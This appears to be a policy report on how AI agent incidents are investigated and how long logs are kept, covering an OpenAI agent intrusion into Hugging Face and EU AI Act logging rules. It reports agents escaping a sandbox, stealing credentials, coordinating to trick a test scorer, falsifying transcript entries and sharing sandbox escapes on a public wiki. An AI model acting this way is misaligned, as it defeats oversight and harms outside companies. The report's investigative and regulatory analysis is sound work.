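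Hugging Face first tried to read the logs with leading commercial models. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Any organisation that plans to read agent logs with AI could run into the same filters, so it should test its chosen model before an incident.

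These records did not show who the agents belonged to. On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know which model the intruder had used, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one the intruder had downloaded.

On 28 July, Hugging Face published a longer reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which Willison (2026) calls extremely detailed. The reconstruction, whose summary Schneier (2026) quotes, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face could not have assembled it from its own logs alone. The agents had taken over a sandbox that another company was renting from a cloud provider, and used it as their base. While shutting the attack down, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched them with records from its own platform. It could have reconstructed much less if the agents had deleted those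 logs or used a base it could not reach.

The reconstruction was good enough to establish the damage. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests, and had not altered any public models or datasets. For most victims, the extent of the damage is the most urgent question, and they can answer it without knowing the agent's reasoning.

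Identifying the agents took evidence from both companies. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. It also told OpenAI that it had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

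Hugging Face was less able to explain why the agents broke in. It believed they wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that most were looking for information about the program that scored the test, which they hoped to trick. The researchers had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts.

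The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and many of the agents expressed both motives. Still, an agent that downloads a private dataset leaves the same entry in Hugging Face's logs whatever its motive. The agents' reasoning also showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. Someone reading only their commands would have had to guess this.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

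The outside researchers agreed on terms with OpenAI on 29 July and made three two-day visits to its offices. One of their two main sources was a copy of the message board. It had about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments, because agents had to split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. The entries made up over 70,000 complete messages and files.

The other source was a set of roughly 285 transcripts, and how they were selected mattered as much as how many there were. OpenAI supplied about 80 at the start of the first visit and about 200 more before that visit ended. During the second visit, it explained that it had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used.

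This search could only find agents that took steps OpenAI already knew about. It was a sensible method for a security team trying to learn how the intruders got in, but it would tend to miss an agent that organised others, supplied a tool or spent days on a related plan without touching Hugging Face. The researchers suspected this, and warned in a draft on 7 August that they seemed to have only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their calculation on a larger scale, estimated that they had roughly 30%, and invited them back.

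| | First two visits | Third visit |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 285 | 1,196, some of them already supplied; about 1,300 in all |
| How OpenAI selected them | Signs of known steps in the intrusion | Every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address |
| Share of the agents' message-board activity | About 30% | A bit over 90% |

The search for the third visit was simple enough for the researchers to understand and test. It also did not depend on a theory of the attack, since the only criterion was that an agent had used the board.

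With the larger set, the researchers corrected some misunderstandings. Many messages contained the word PHASEONE, which the researchers had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually part of the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. Until the third visit, the researchers had also been unsure whether a name on the board always belonged to the same agent, and how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. A report based on only the 285 transcripts could have quoted them accurately and still missed how the agents organised themselves.

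A short retention window would have prevented this correction. If OpenAI had deleted transcripts after 30 days, as Copilot Studio does by default, those from 7 to 13 July would have been gone by 12 August, before the third visit began on 15 August. OpenAI knew of the incident by 20 July, early enough to place a legal hold, but a hold limited to the transcripts that looked relevant then would have preserved only about 30% of the activity. Investigators should therefore preserve every session from the period before deciding which ones matter.

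### Missing times and missing pieces

Even the larger set of transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions. Each transcript gave only an approximate start and end time, though some agents ran for days. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the exact times with the time and computing power available. By contrast, a hobbyist's OpenClaw transcript records a time with every tool result.

In an attack by hundreds of agents, investigators need to know the order of events to tell who discovered a method and who copied it. The researchers therefore estimated the times. Agents sometimes saw a clock, for instance when they ran a command that returns the date. Suppose an agent saw the time t₁ and later the time t₂, with n transcript steps from one to the other. The researchers placed step k at

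t₁ + (k/n)(t₂ − t₁).

If an agent saw the time 14:00 and then 14:10, with 40 steps in between, the tenth step would get the time 14:02:30. This assumes every step takes equally long, which is not true, but the error is usually small when the known times are close together.

To test the method, the researchers hid known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden time often has close neighbours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes. The estimates are accurate enough to follow an attack that unfolded over four days, but not to determine which of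 two agents acted first within the same minute.

OpenAI's system sometimes reset the containers in which the agents ran, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript. The researchers estimate that resets erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. Messages posted before a reset stayed on the board, so investigators could sometimes read them but not see what had led the agent to write them. An unknown number of transcripts also break off early.

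Agents had also made false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all those the researchers found were small. OpenAI writes that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors.

### Checking the record with 100 messages

Investigators who receive records from a company usually can't tell how much it has left out. Here the researchers could estimate it, because two systems had separately recorded the same events. The package server had stored the messages from the message board, and OpenAI's evaluation system had stored the agents' transcripts, so every message should match an action in some transcript. Gruber and Hilgert's tampering check for OpenClaw uses the same idea.

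The researchers drew 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, leaving out file fragments. For each one, an AI agent searched the transcripts for the exact action that wrote it. It found the action for 93 messages. It linked six more to a particular agent without finding the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a reset had removed the relevant part. One message had no identifiable author.

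From this, the researchers concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. A sample of 100 leaves some room for error. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.6% to almost 100% for the share of messages from known agents (99 of 100), and from about 86% to 97% for the share of actions captured (93 of 100). The results are more convincing because they fit the separate estimate of what resets had removed.

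The test measures only what passed through this board. An agent that only read messages could not appear in the sample. Agents also communicated in other places on the package server and exchanged some files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the server, and the researchers' own searches suggested that the other channels were minor.

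The copy of the board may also not be fully reliable. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had again taken administrator control of the server, which could have let them change or delete messages. The researchers saw agents try this earlier and fail. They think it unlikely that anyone altered the board significantly, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check this against.

Few companies could run such a test on their own agents, because it requires a second record from somebody else's system. The wholesaler could compare the emails in an agent's transcript with its mail server's log. But if the agent had only read files and changed nothing outside its own session, there might be no second record to compare with the transcript.

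### What OpenAI's terms left out

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. It chose 26 June because an agent first gained administrator control of the package server that day, and 13 July because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place then. This excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which peaked on 19 July.

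Within those dates, almost everything the researchers saw came from 7 July or later. They read one transcript from before the server's rebuild and no messages from the message board agents were using then. OpenAI assured the researchers that they were missing no critical steps, but they could not verify this. Those messages may still exist, since OpenAI preserved the old server's storage.

The terms also limited the researchers' questions to what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. The researchers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

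The outside investigators also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either. New runs could have helped to explain the agents' actions in July, for example by showing whether the same model attacks outside systems when its task is possible, though they would not have established what those actions were.

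OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The researchers paraphrased other passages and marked them as paraphrases, but readers can't judge whether a paraphrase is fair. OpenAI also removed details of how it trained the main model and how the resets worked, which it regards as trade secrets. The researchers state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

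METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Readers cannot tell which passages it affected.

The investigators nevertheless call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for outside investigations. The praise is fair with respect to access to records. OpenAI let them return twice, answered their questions during its own inquiry, and supplied the data that showed its first selection was weak. The Commerce Department and the British cyber agency got much less access from Microsoft after the 2023 email theft.

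The complaint that the terms were too narrow is also fair. The company under investigation chose the dates, agreed on the questions and edited the result, and it could have refused to take part. Fortune (2026) reports that after later discoveries about OpenAI's agents, the New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether they proved that mandatory requirements should replace voluntary ones. A regulator with its own powers could have asked for the records from May, whether or not OpenAI considered them part of the same incident.

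### Too much text for people to read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, which would take one person more than 20 years to read at eight hours a day. The researchers had six days on site. They relied on AI agents to search and classify the material and pick out passages. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI for this work and accepted no other payment.

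The AI readers made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, the AI summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the researchers could check in full.

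Another problem was that the researchers analyzed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run some of the agents in the attack. They found no case of it lying in its analysis, but could not be confident that they would have noticed. A second reading by another developer's model would have been a useful check. OpenAI could have allowed this and still kept the transcripts on its premises by running a downloadable model on its own machines, as Hugging Face had done.

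This limitation will apply to many investigations of deployed agents. Even if the wholesaler kept every transcript for a year, it would still need to find the few that mattered, and its staff would probably use AI for that too. A narrow search, like the State Department's mailbox alarm, is easier to verify than an AI model's summary, but it finds only what its designers thought to look for.

### Suspected agents on a public wiki

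On 4 September, nine days after the two reports appeared, independent researchers announced that they had found another message board, this one on the open web. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) names them as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. Von Arx and Byrd had been searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. On DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, they found more than 15,000 edits in which agents appeared to share test answers and ways around their restrictions.

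The outside investigators had no access to OpenAI's records, so they had to identify the agents from what the site had kept. According to TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, about half of the accounts had names that suggested a link with OpenAI. Publicly accessible server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. This evidence is circumstantial, since anyone can choose such a name and Azure has many other customers. The accounts also worked together, for example by creating backup pages when moderators removed their posts, which suggests a group of agents but does not show who was running them.

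Other evidence makes the link to OpenAI more likely. TNW cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known of the activity for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI staff had told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the Hugging Face attack had been improvising message boards since at least May, when the wiki activity began. But Wijk and colleagues mention similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's.

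The clearest difference from the earlier investigation is in how well each group could count the agents. *Brief independent investigation* could match messages to transcripts to estimate how many agents wrote them, whereas the wiki showed only names. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* puts the number of names at 3,700 over six weeks, but one agent may have used several names, and several agents may have shared one. The researchers acknowledge gaps in their knowledge of what the agents did. They could see an agent's posts, but not its instructions, its reasoning or what it did elsewhere with the answers it received.

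The wiki had an advantage over most company logs because it kept its edits and let anyone read them. Records of activity that began in May were still there in late August. Nobody needed OpenAI's permission to read them, and OpenAI could not set the dates or remove a quotation.

Volunteers soon found more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that researchers think these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, because they were allowed to use the web and did not have to escape from a sandbox. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, points out that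 Wikimedia discovered this itself rather than hearing of it from OpenAI.

If OpenAI's transcripts still exist, they would be the best way to confirm or rule out the link for all these sites. TNW reports that fifteen state attorneys general have ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the Hugging Face incident, including notes that its agents left for later versions of themselves. If the wiki agents came from separate runs, an order limited to that incident might not cover their transcripts.

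## The EU AI Act: six months of logs, within limits

The outside researchers who read OpenAI's transcripts did so at the company's invitation. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require companies to keep certain logs for at least six months and show them to the authorities on request. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, including providers based outside the EU. The logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems and do not begin until December 2027.

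### Why most office and coding agents fall outside

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, law enforcement and migration. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that must pass an outside check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device.

The classification depends much more on the provider's intended purpose than on the system's capabilities. Microsoft and Anthropic sell Copilot and Cowork for general office work, which Annex III does not mention, so neither product is normally high-risk, although both can read confidential files. Coding agents usually fall outside the high-risk category for the same reason. They are also unlikely to count as safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the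 Act, explains that AI has no safety function if it only assists users, automates work or makes a service more efficient. The Act would therefore impose no logging duties for the wholesaler's purchasing agent, even after it leaked the price list.

Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use brings it into scope and takes on the provider's duties. If it asked Cowork to rank job applicants, the wholesaler could become legally responsible for logging in software it did not write and cannot change, and few managers who make such a request will know this.

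Providers can also argue that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a standard layout. The provider makes this judgement itself, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so an agent that scores applicants would remain high-risk.

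Suppose that in 2028 the wholesaler needs new warehouse managers and rents a recruitment agent from a software firm. The firm built the agent on a third company's model and runs it as an online service. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system extracts information from each CV, converts it into a form that it can compare with the job description, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist, from which a recruiter chooses.

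The software firm is the provider and must make sure the whole system complies, although it may know little about how the model works. The wholesaler is the deployer. The model company has duties under the Act, such as giving the software firm technical information, but it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment agent.

### Article 12: the system must be able to log

*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use.

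The article specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Logs from these systems must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

The software firm has no such list to follow. It might record every prompt, tool call and result, or only each applicant's score and the time. The difference would matter if an applicant hid instructions in a CV telling the agent to rank it first. An investigator would need the text the model received, and Article 12 does not expressly require the firm to keep it. A regulator could still object to the shorter log. Prompt injection is a well-known risk for agents that read strangers' documents, so the firm would struggle to justify logs that could not reveal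 it.

Article 12 also covers the system's ability to log, and does not expressly require the deployer to leave logging on. Other articles partly fill this gap by requiring the provider to explain the logging functions where relevant and the deployer to follow the instructions for use. But if the instructions described logging as optional, as Microsoft's do for Copilot Studio transcripts, a deployer could turn it off and have fewer logs to keep.

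### Articles 19 and 26(6): six months, if the company controls the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep logs, and Article 26(6) places a matching duty on deployers. Under the text of Article 19 in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the period must be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system and at least six months. Providers that are financial institutions keep the logs with the other documentation that financial law requires.

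Six months improves on some of the defaults described earlier. If the software firm had built its agent in Copilot Studio and relied on the transcripts as its logs, it would have to replace the job that deletes them after 30 days. But both duties apply only to logs "under their control", and the Act does not define control.

| Record of the wholesaler's recruitment | Who holds it | Duty to keep it under Articles 19 and 26(6) |
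|---|---|---|
| The agent's log of scores and shortlists | The software firm | At least six months |
| Agent logs that the wholesaler has exported | The wholesaler | At least six months |
| Recruiters' notes and decisions in the personnel system | The wholesaler | None, because the agent did not generate them |
| Prompts and outputs on the model's servers | The model company | None |

The prompts sent to the model company include the applicants' CVs, and the outputs include the reasons the model gave for its scores. The model company can delete its copy after 30 days without breaking either article. The software firm can solve the problem by recording everything it sends to the model and receives from it. It would then need the model company's copy only to check its own.

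Other arrangements are less clear. When a monitoring company stores logs on the software firm's instructions, the software firm can probably retrieve them and so controls them. But if the software firm only lets the wholesaler view the logs on a web page, the wholesaler cannot download them or stop their deletion, so its own duty to keep logs may not apply to them. That matters little while the software firm keeps the logs. If the firm closed or ended the contract, the wholesaler might have no record of how it had chosen its staff. A deployer can avoid this by having the contract require regular exports of the logs.

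The six-month minimum also does not apply where other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise, so a specific law could set a shorter or longer period. It is less clear whether the general principle of data minimisation can shorten the period. It probably cannot, because the General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations process data to meet a legal obligation. An applicant who asked the software firm to erase her data after two months could not normally make it delete logs that Article 19 requires.

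After six months, the software firm must now justify keeping thousands of CVs from rejected applicants, and the privacy arguments made against OpenAI's retained chats apply here too. A cautious lawyer would probably advise deletion at six months, so many companies may keep logs only for the legal minimum.

### Article 21: access for authorities

A national authority that wants the logs has to send the provider a reasoned request. Under Article 21, the provider must then give access to the logs it controls and to the documents that show the system complies. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate with the authorities.

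The Act gives the rejected applicant no comparable right to the logs. Article 86 lets her ask the wholesaler to explain the agent's role in the decision, and data-protection law lets her request her own personal data. Neither would normally show her how the agent treated the other applicants, which she would need to know to tell whether it discriminated. She depends on an authority or a court to get that information.

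Supervision also depends on whether the same company built the agent and the model. National authorities would oversee the wholesaler's agent because its model came from another company. If the model company sold its own recruitment agent, the European Commission's AI Office would generally have exclusive power over it. The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

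A national authority that suspects a problem in such a system has to ask the AI Office to act. Under the text in the Official Journal, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If the authority learned of a discriminatory shortlist 75 days after the agent produced it and the AI Office took the full four months, the reply would come about 195 days after the shortlist. A log kept for exactly six months would already have been deleted. The authority should therefore ask the company to preserve the logs at the same time as it contacts the AI Office.

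### Article 73: reporting without destroying the evidence

Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines these incidents by their consequences, and Article 73 sets a deadline for each kind, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
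| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and the provider has to report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. It can send an incomplete report and add to it later. If the wholesaler found that its agent had been marking down women, this could count as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and the software firm would have at most 15 days to report it.

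The provider must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The software firm could not, for example, wipe the agent's memory to see whether the bias disappeared and report the incident afterwards. This rule protects evidence that the logs may lack, but it does not require the firm to get the authorities' permission before making changes.

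The rule has two weaknesses for an agent like this one. It binds the provider, so it would not stop the model company from updating or retiring the model during the investigation. Article 73 also does not expressly require anyone to stop deleting logs, so the six-month period keeps running during the investigation unless the company or an authority suspends deletion.

Many attacks on agents would never reach this stage. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on the views of 23 experts, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out that the reporting duty depends on harm, not on whether someone has compromised the system. EchoLeak would not have to be reported unless it caused one of the listed harms. If an attacker gains control of the recruitment agent and the software firm notices before the agent has ranked anyone, the firm may not have to report the attack, even though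 other customers could be facing the same one.

### A compromise that takes longer than six months to notice

Pustozerova and colleagues also argue that an attack built up in small steps may go unnoticed for six months. If an agent has a memory, an intruder can plant pieces of text in it that can each look harmless. The agent's behaviour changes only once enough pieces have accumulated.

The retention rule needs one more term for such an attack. Let S be the time from the first planted item to the last, and let D now run from the last item to its discovery. With H still the time needed to stop deletion, the complete history survives only if

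S + D + H < R.

Suppose a dishonest employment agency sends the wholesaler a series of CVs with hidden text, and the recruitment agent saves parts of that text as notes on what makes a good candidate. The first CV arrives on 10 January 2028 and the last on 10 May, so S is 121 days. On 20 August, 102 days later, a recruiter notices that nearly every shortlist favours the agency's candidates. The companies take another nine days to suspend log deletion, 232 days after the first CV arrived. The oldest log still available on that date, 29 August, is from 29 February.

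Investigators could see months of distorted shortlists but not the first CVs that distorted them. The agent's memory might still contain the planted notes, but it might not show where they came from. The agency could say that the agent had reached its own conclusions about good candidates, and the wholesaler would find this hard to disprove from the later CVs alone.

Pustozerova and colleagues do not present a real case in which a six-month log expired too soon, and they note that documented attacks on agents are still fairly rare. The weakness they describe is plausible, but they do not establish how often it will matter. Their other criticism, that the Act does not require logs to include tool calls, memory changes or task delegation, is easier to act on. A year of logged shortlists would not have revealed the planted notes if the log never recorded what the agent wrote to its memory.

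### What system logs miss about human supervision

Even a complete record of what the agent did may not explain a bad hiring decision, because a person made the final choice. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It argues that many failures begin when nobody is sure who is responsible, or when people accept an answer without checking it or fail to correct a mistake.

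The paper proposes that logs should also show when authority passes between parties, whether the system is playing its declared role, when a person reviews its work, how people repair errors and who owns the final decision. It tests the idea on an invented hiring process and on *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case in which an airline had to compensate a passenger because its chatbot gave wrong information about refunds.

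In the wholesaler's recruitment, for example, the software firm describes its agent as an assistant that suggests candidates. Suppose a recruiter receives 200 recommended rejections from it one afternoon and approves them all within three minutes. The agent's log shows 200 scores and 200 recommendations, and the personnel system shows 200 human decisions. Both records are accurate, but neither shows that the agent in effect made the decisions. To discover this, an investigator needs to know which applications the recruiter opened and for how long.

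It is less certain that Article 12 already requires such records, although the paper's argument implies that it does. The article requires logging of events that help the deployer monitor the system, which could include the recruiter's approvals. But the only people it mentions are those who verify biometric matches. Lawmakers evidently knew how to require a record of human review and did so for only one type of system. A court could reasonably conclude that providers of other systems can choose whether to log it.

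Such logs would also monitor employees. A record of how long each recruiter spends on each CV could help prove that nobody supervised the agent, but a manager could use it to punish slow workers. It would also be easy to misread, since a recruiter who spent little time on a CV may have already discussed the candidate in a meeting. Investigators could answer most of their questions with less surveillance if the logs recorded who approved a decision, what that person could see at the time and whether they changed the agent's recommendation.

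### The case for a flexible rule

The Act does not list the contents of every log, and for good reason. The same article has to cover recruitment agents, exam-marking software, credit scoring and parts of medical devices, and a list detailed enough for one of these would be wrong for most of the others.

Technology also changes faster than legislation. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before companies widely used agents based on language models. A fixed list of what to log, written then, would probably have omitted tool calls and memory, so providers could have complied without recording anything useful about an agent. The Act's general wording at least allows an authority to ask for records of both.

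According to *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a 2025 draft standard on AI logging from the European standards body CEN, developers often cannot tell what they need to log until a system is in use, and its users' needs may change later. Logging also costs money and can slow the system down. Pustozerova and colleagues want more detailed records but accept that researchers have not yet worked out how to balance evidence against storage costs and privacy.

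These arguments are persuasive about what a log should contain but weaker about how long to keep it. Because a provider may not know in advance which events will matter, it has reason to keep the log until problems have had time to appear. A duty to keep logs for an "appropriate" period could achieve this if authorities enforced it, but a provider looking for certainty will naturally rely on six months, the only number in the text.

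### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July and postponed them.

| High-risk system | New starting date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason was that the technical standards were late. The Official Journal also cites delays in setting up national authorities. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, reports that the Commission wanted the duties to start only once standards were available, with a final deadline. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Companies therefore know when the duties begin, but may have to meet them without finished standards.

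Some systems will be exempt for longer. If the software firm lawfully puts its recruitment agent on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep supplying the same agent without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A provider may revise an agent every few weeks, so the exemption could end quickly if replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. Otherwise, it could last for years. The law firm Cooley gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

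Because of the delay, providers also have to report serious incidents before they have to keep logs. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, while the logging requirements have not. A provider might therefore have to report a serious incident in 2027 without logs to explain it. Even the reporting duty is uncertain, because the rules that define a high-risk system are also postponed. A provider could argue that until those rules apply, it has no high-risk system to report on.

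### Two unfinished standards

Standards are supposed to turn Article 12 into instructions engineers can follow. They are voluntary, but a company that complies with a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially listed for the Act, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and none on logging.

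Two logging standards are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI systems of any kind, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the international text had reached its final draft and that the European one had gone to national standards bodies for comment and voting.

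| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What AI systems should log, when, and who may read the logs | How to meet Article 12, with separate rules for remote biometric identification |
| Stage reached in 2026 | Final draft | Draft open for comment since 28 May |
| Planned European publication | 14 June 2027 | 30 May 2027 |

Under the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, providers choose what to log mainly based on risk. They have to explain their choice of events and justify any limits due to privacy or storage. Possible sources include exchanges between the system and its components and the use of external data, which would cover an agent's tool calls and the web pages it reads. But the draft lists these only as things a log "can" include. It also recommends timestamps but doesn't require them in every case. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to estimate when the agents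 acted because timestamps were missing.

The draft lists three kinds of trigger for a log entry: normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, human oversight here means interventions by users or operators. The log might therefore show that a recruiter overruled the agent, but it would be less likely to show that the recruiter approved 200 recommendations without reading them, because nobody intervened.

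CEN's draft standard, *prEN 18229-1*, is stricter on retention than the Act. It asks providers to identify hazardous situations and consider whether the resulting harm would be irreversible. If so, they must keep logs for "the period until the harm can be identified and attributed". This is close to the retention rule because it ties R to the discovery delay D. A recruitment provider that expected discrimination to become visible only after a year of hiring would have to keep its logs for longer than six months.

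The effect would depend on the provider's own estimate of D, which it has to make before anything goes wrong, and on what counts as irreversible. An applicant who loses a job to somebody else usually cannot get it back, but a provider might argue that money can compensate her.

The draft's definitions are narrower than an investigator might want. Harm means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. A weakness in the AI system is a hazard only if it is itself a source of harm. Traceability means being able to verify from the logs that the system worked as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. An authority could therefore confirm that the recruitment agent had stayed within its purpose without knowing why it rejected a particular applicant.

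Even if CEN publishes the standard on schedule, companies will have only about six months to apply it before the Annex III duties begin, and the EU will still have to list it. Outsiders have had difficulty following the development of the standards, and in November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to address this (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters for logging because the standards, rather than the Act, will probably determine what most companies record.

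### US broker-dealers keep records for years

US securities rules require much longer retention. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep business communications for at least three years and certain core records, such as ledgers of trades, for at least six. Both must be easily accessible for the first two years. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, sets a default of six years for records that its own rules require and that have no other stated retention period.

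The rule also addresses record tampering and storage by outside companies, both of which the AI Act leaves largely to standards and contracts. A broker-dealer that stores records electronically must either use a system that prevents anyone from changing or erasing them, or keep an audit trail from which it can recreate the originals. If an outside company holds the records, the broker-dealer remains responsible for them, and the outside company must generally give the regulator a written undertaking about access.

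The comparison is limited because broker-dealers are licensed businesses that handle other people's money, and they have built their systems around these rules over decades. Most of their records also concern customers who chose to deal with them. The recruitment agent's logs are full of CVs from people the wholesaler never hired, and keeping those for three years would be much harder to justify under European privacy law.

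The US rules also contain little about agents as such. They apply to types of business record, whatever technology produced them. An email that an agent sends to a customer about a trade is a business communication, so the firm has to keep it. The tool calls and retrieved documents that led to the email may not belong to any listed type. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns that agents' multi-step reasoning can make their results hard to trace or explain. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, and mentions storing logs of prompts and outputs as a way to monitor generative AI. These suggestions create no new duty, so a firm could keep the email for three years without any record of what the agent had read before sending it.

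## What public AI incident databases can and cannot record

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers report serious incidents to the authorities. Everyone else learns about harm from AI agents mainly through news stories, court filings and company announcements. Two public databases collect this material: the AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both help people learn what kinds of harm occur, but neither is designed to hold the logs that would explain those harms.

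### One database edited by people, the other by software

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a document about an AI system that caused or nearly caused harm. A human editor decides whether it describes a new event or one already in the database, and groups all documents about the same event under one numbered incident. The database held 6,173 documents in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) by the organisation's director, McGregor. It held just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared, and its incident numbering had passed 1,800 by late 2026.

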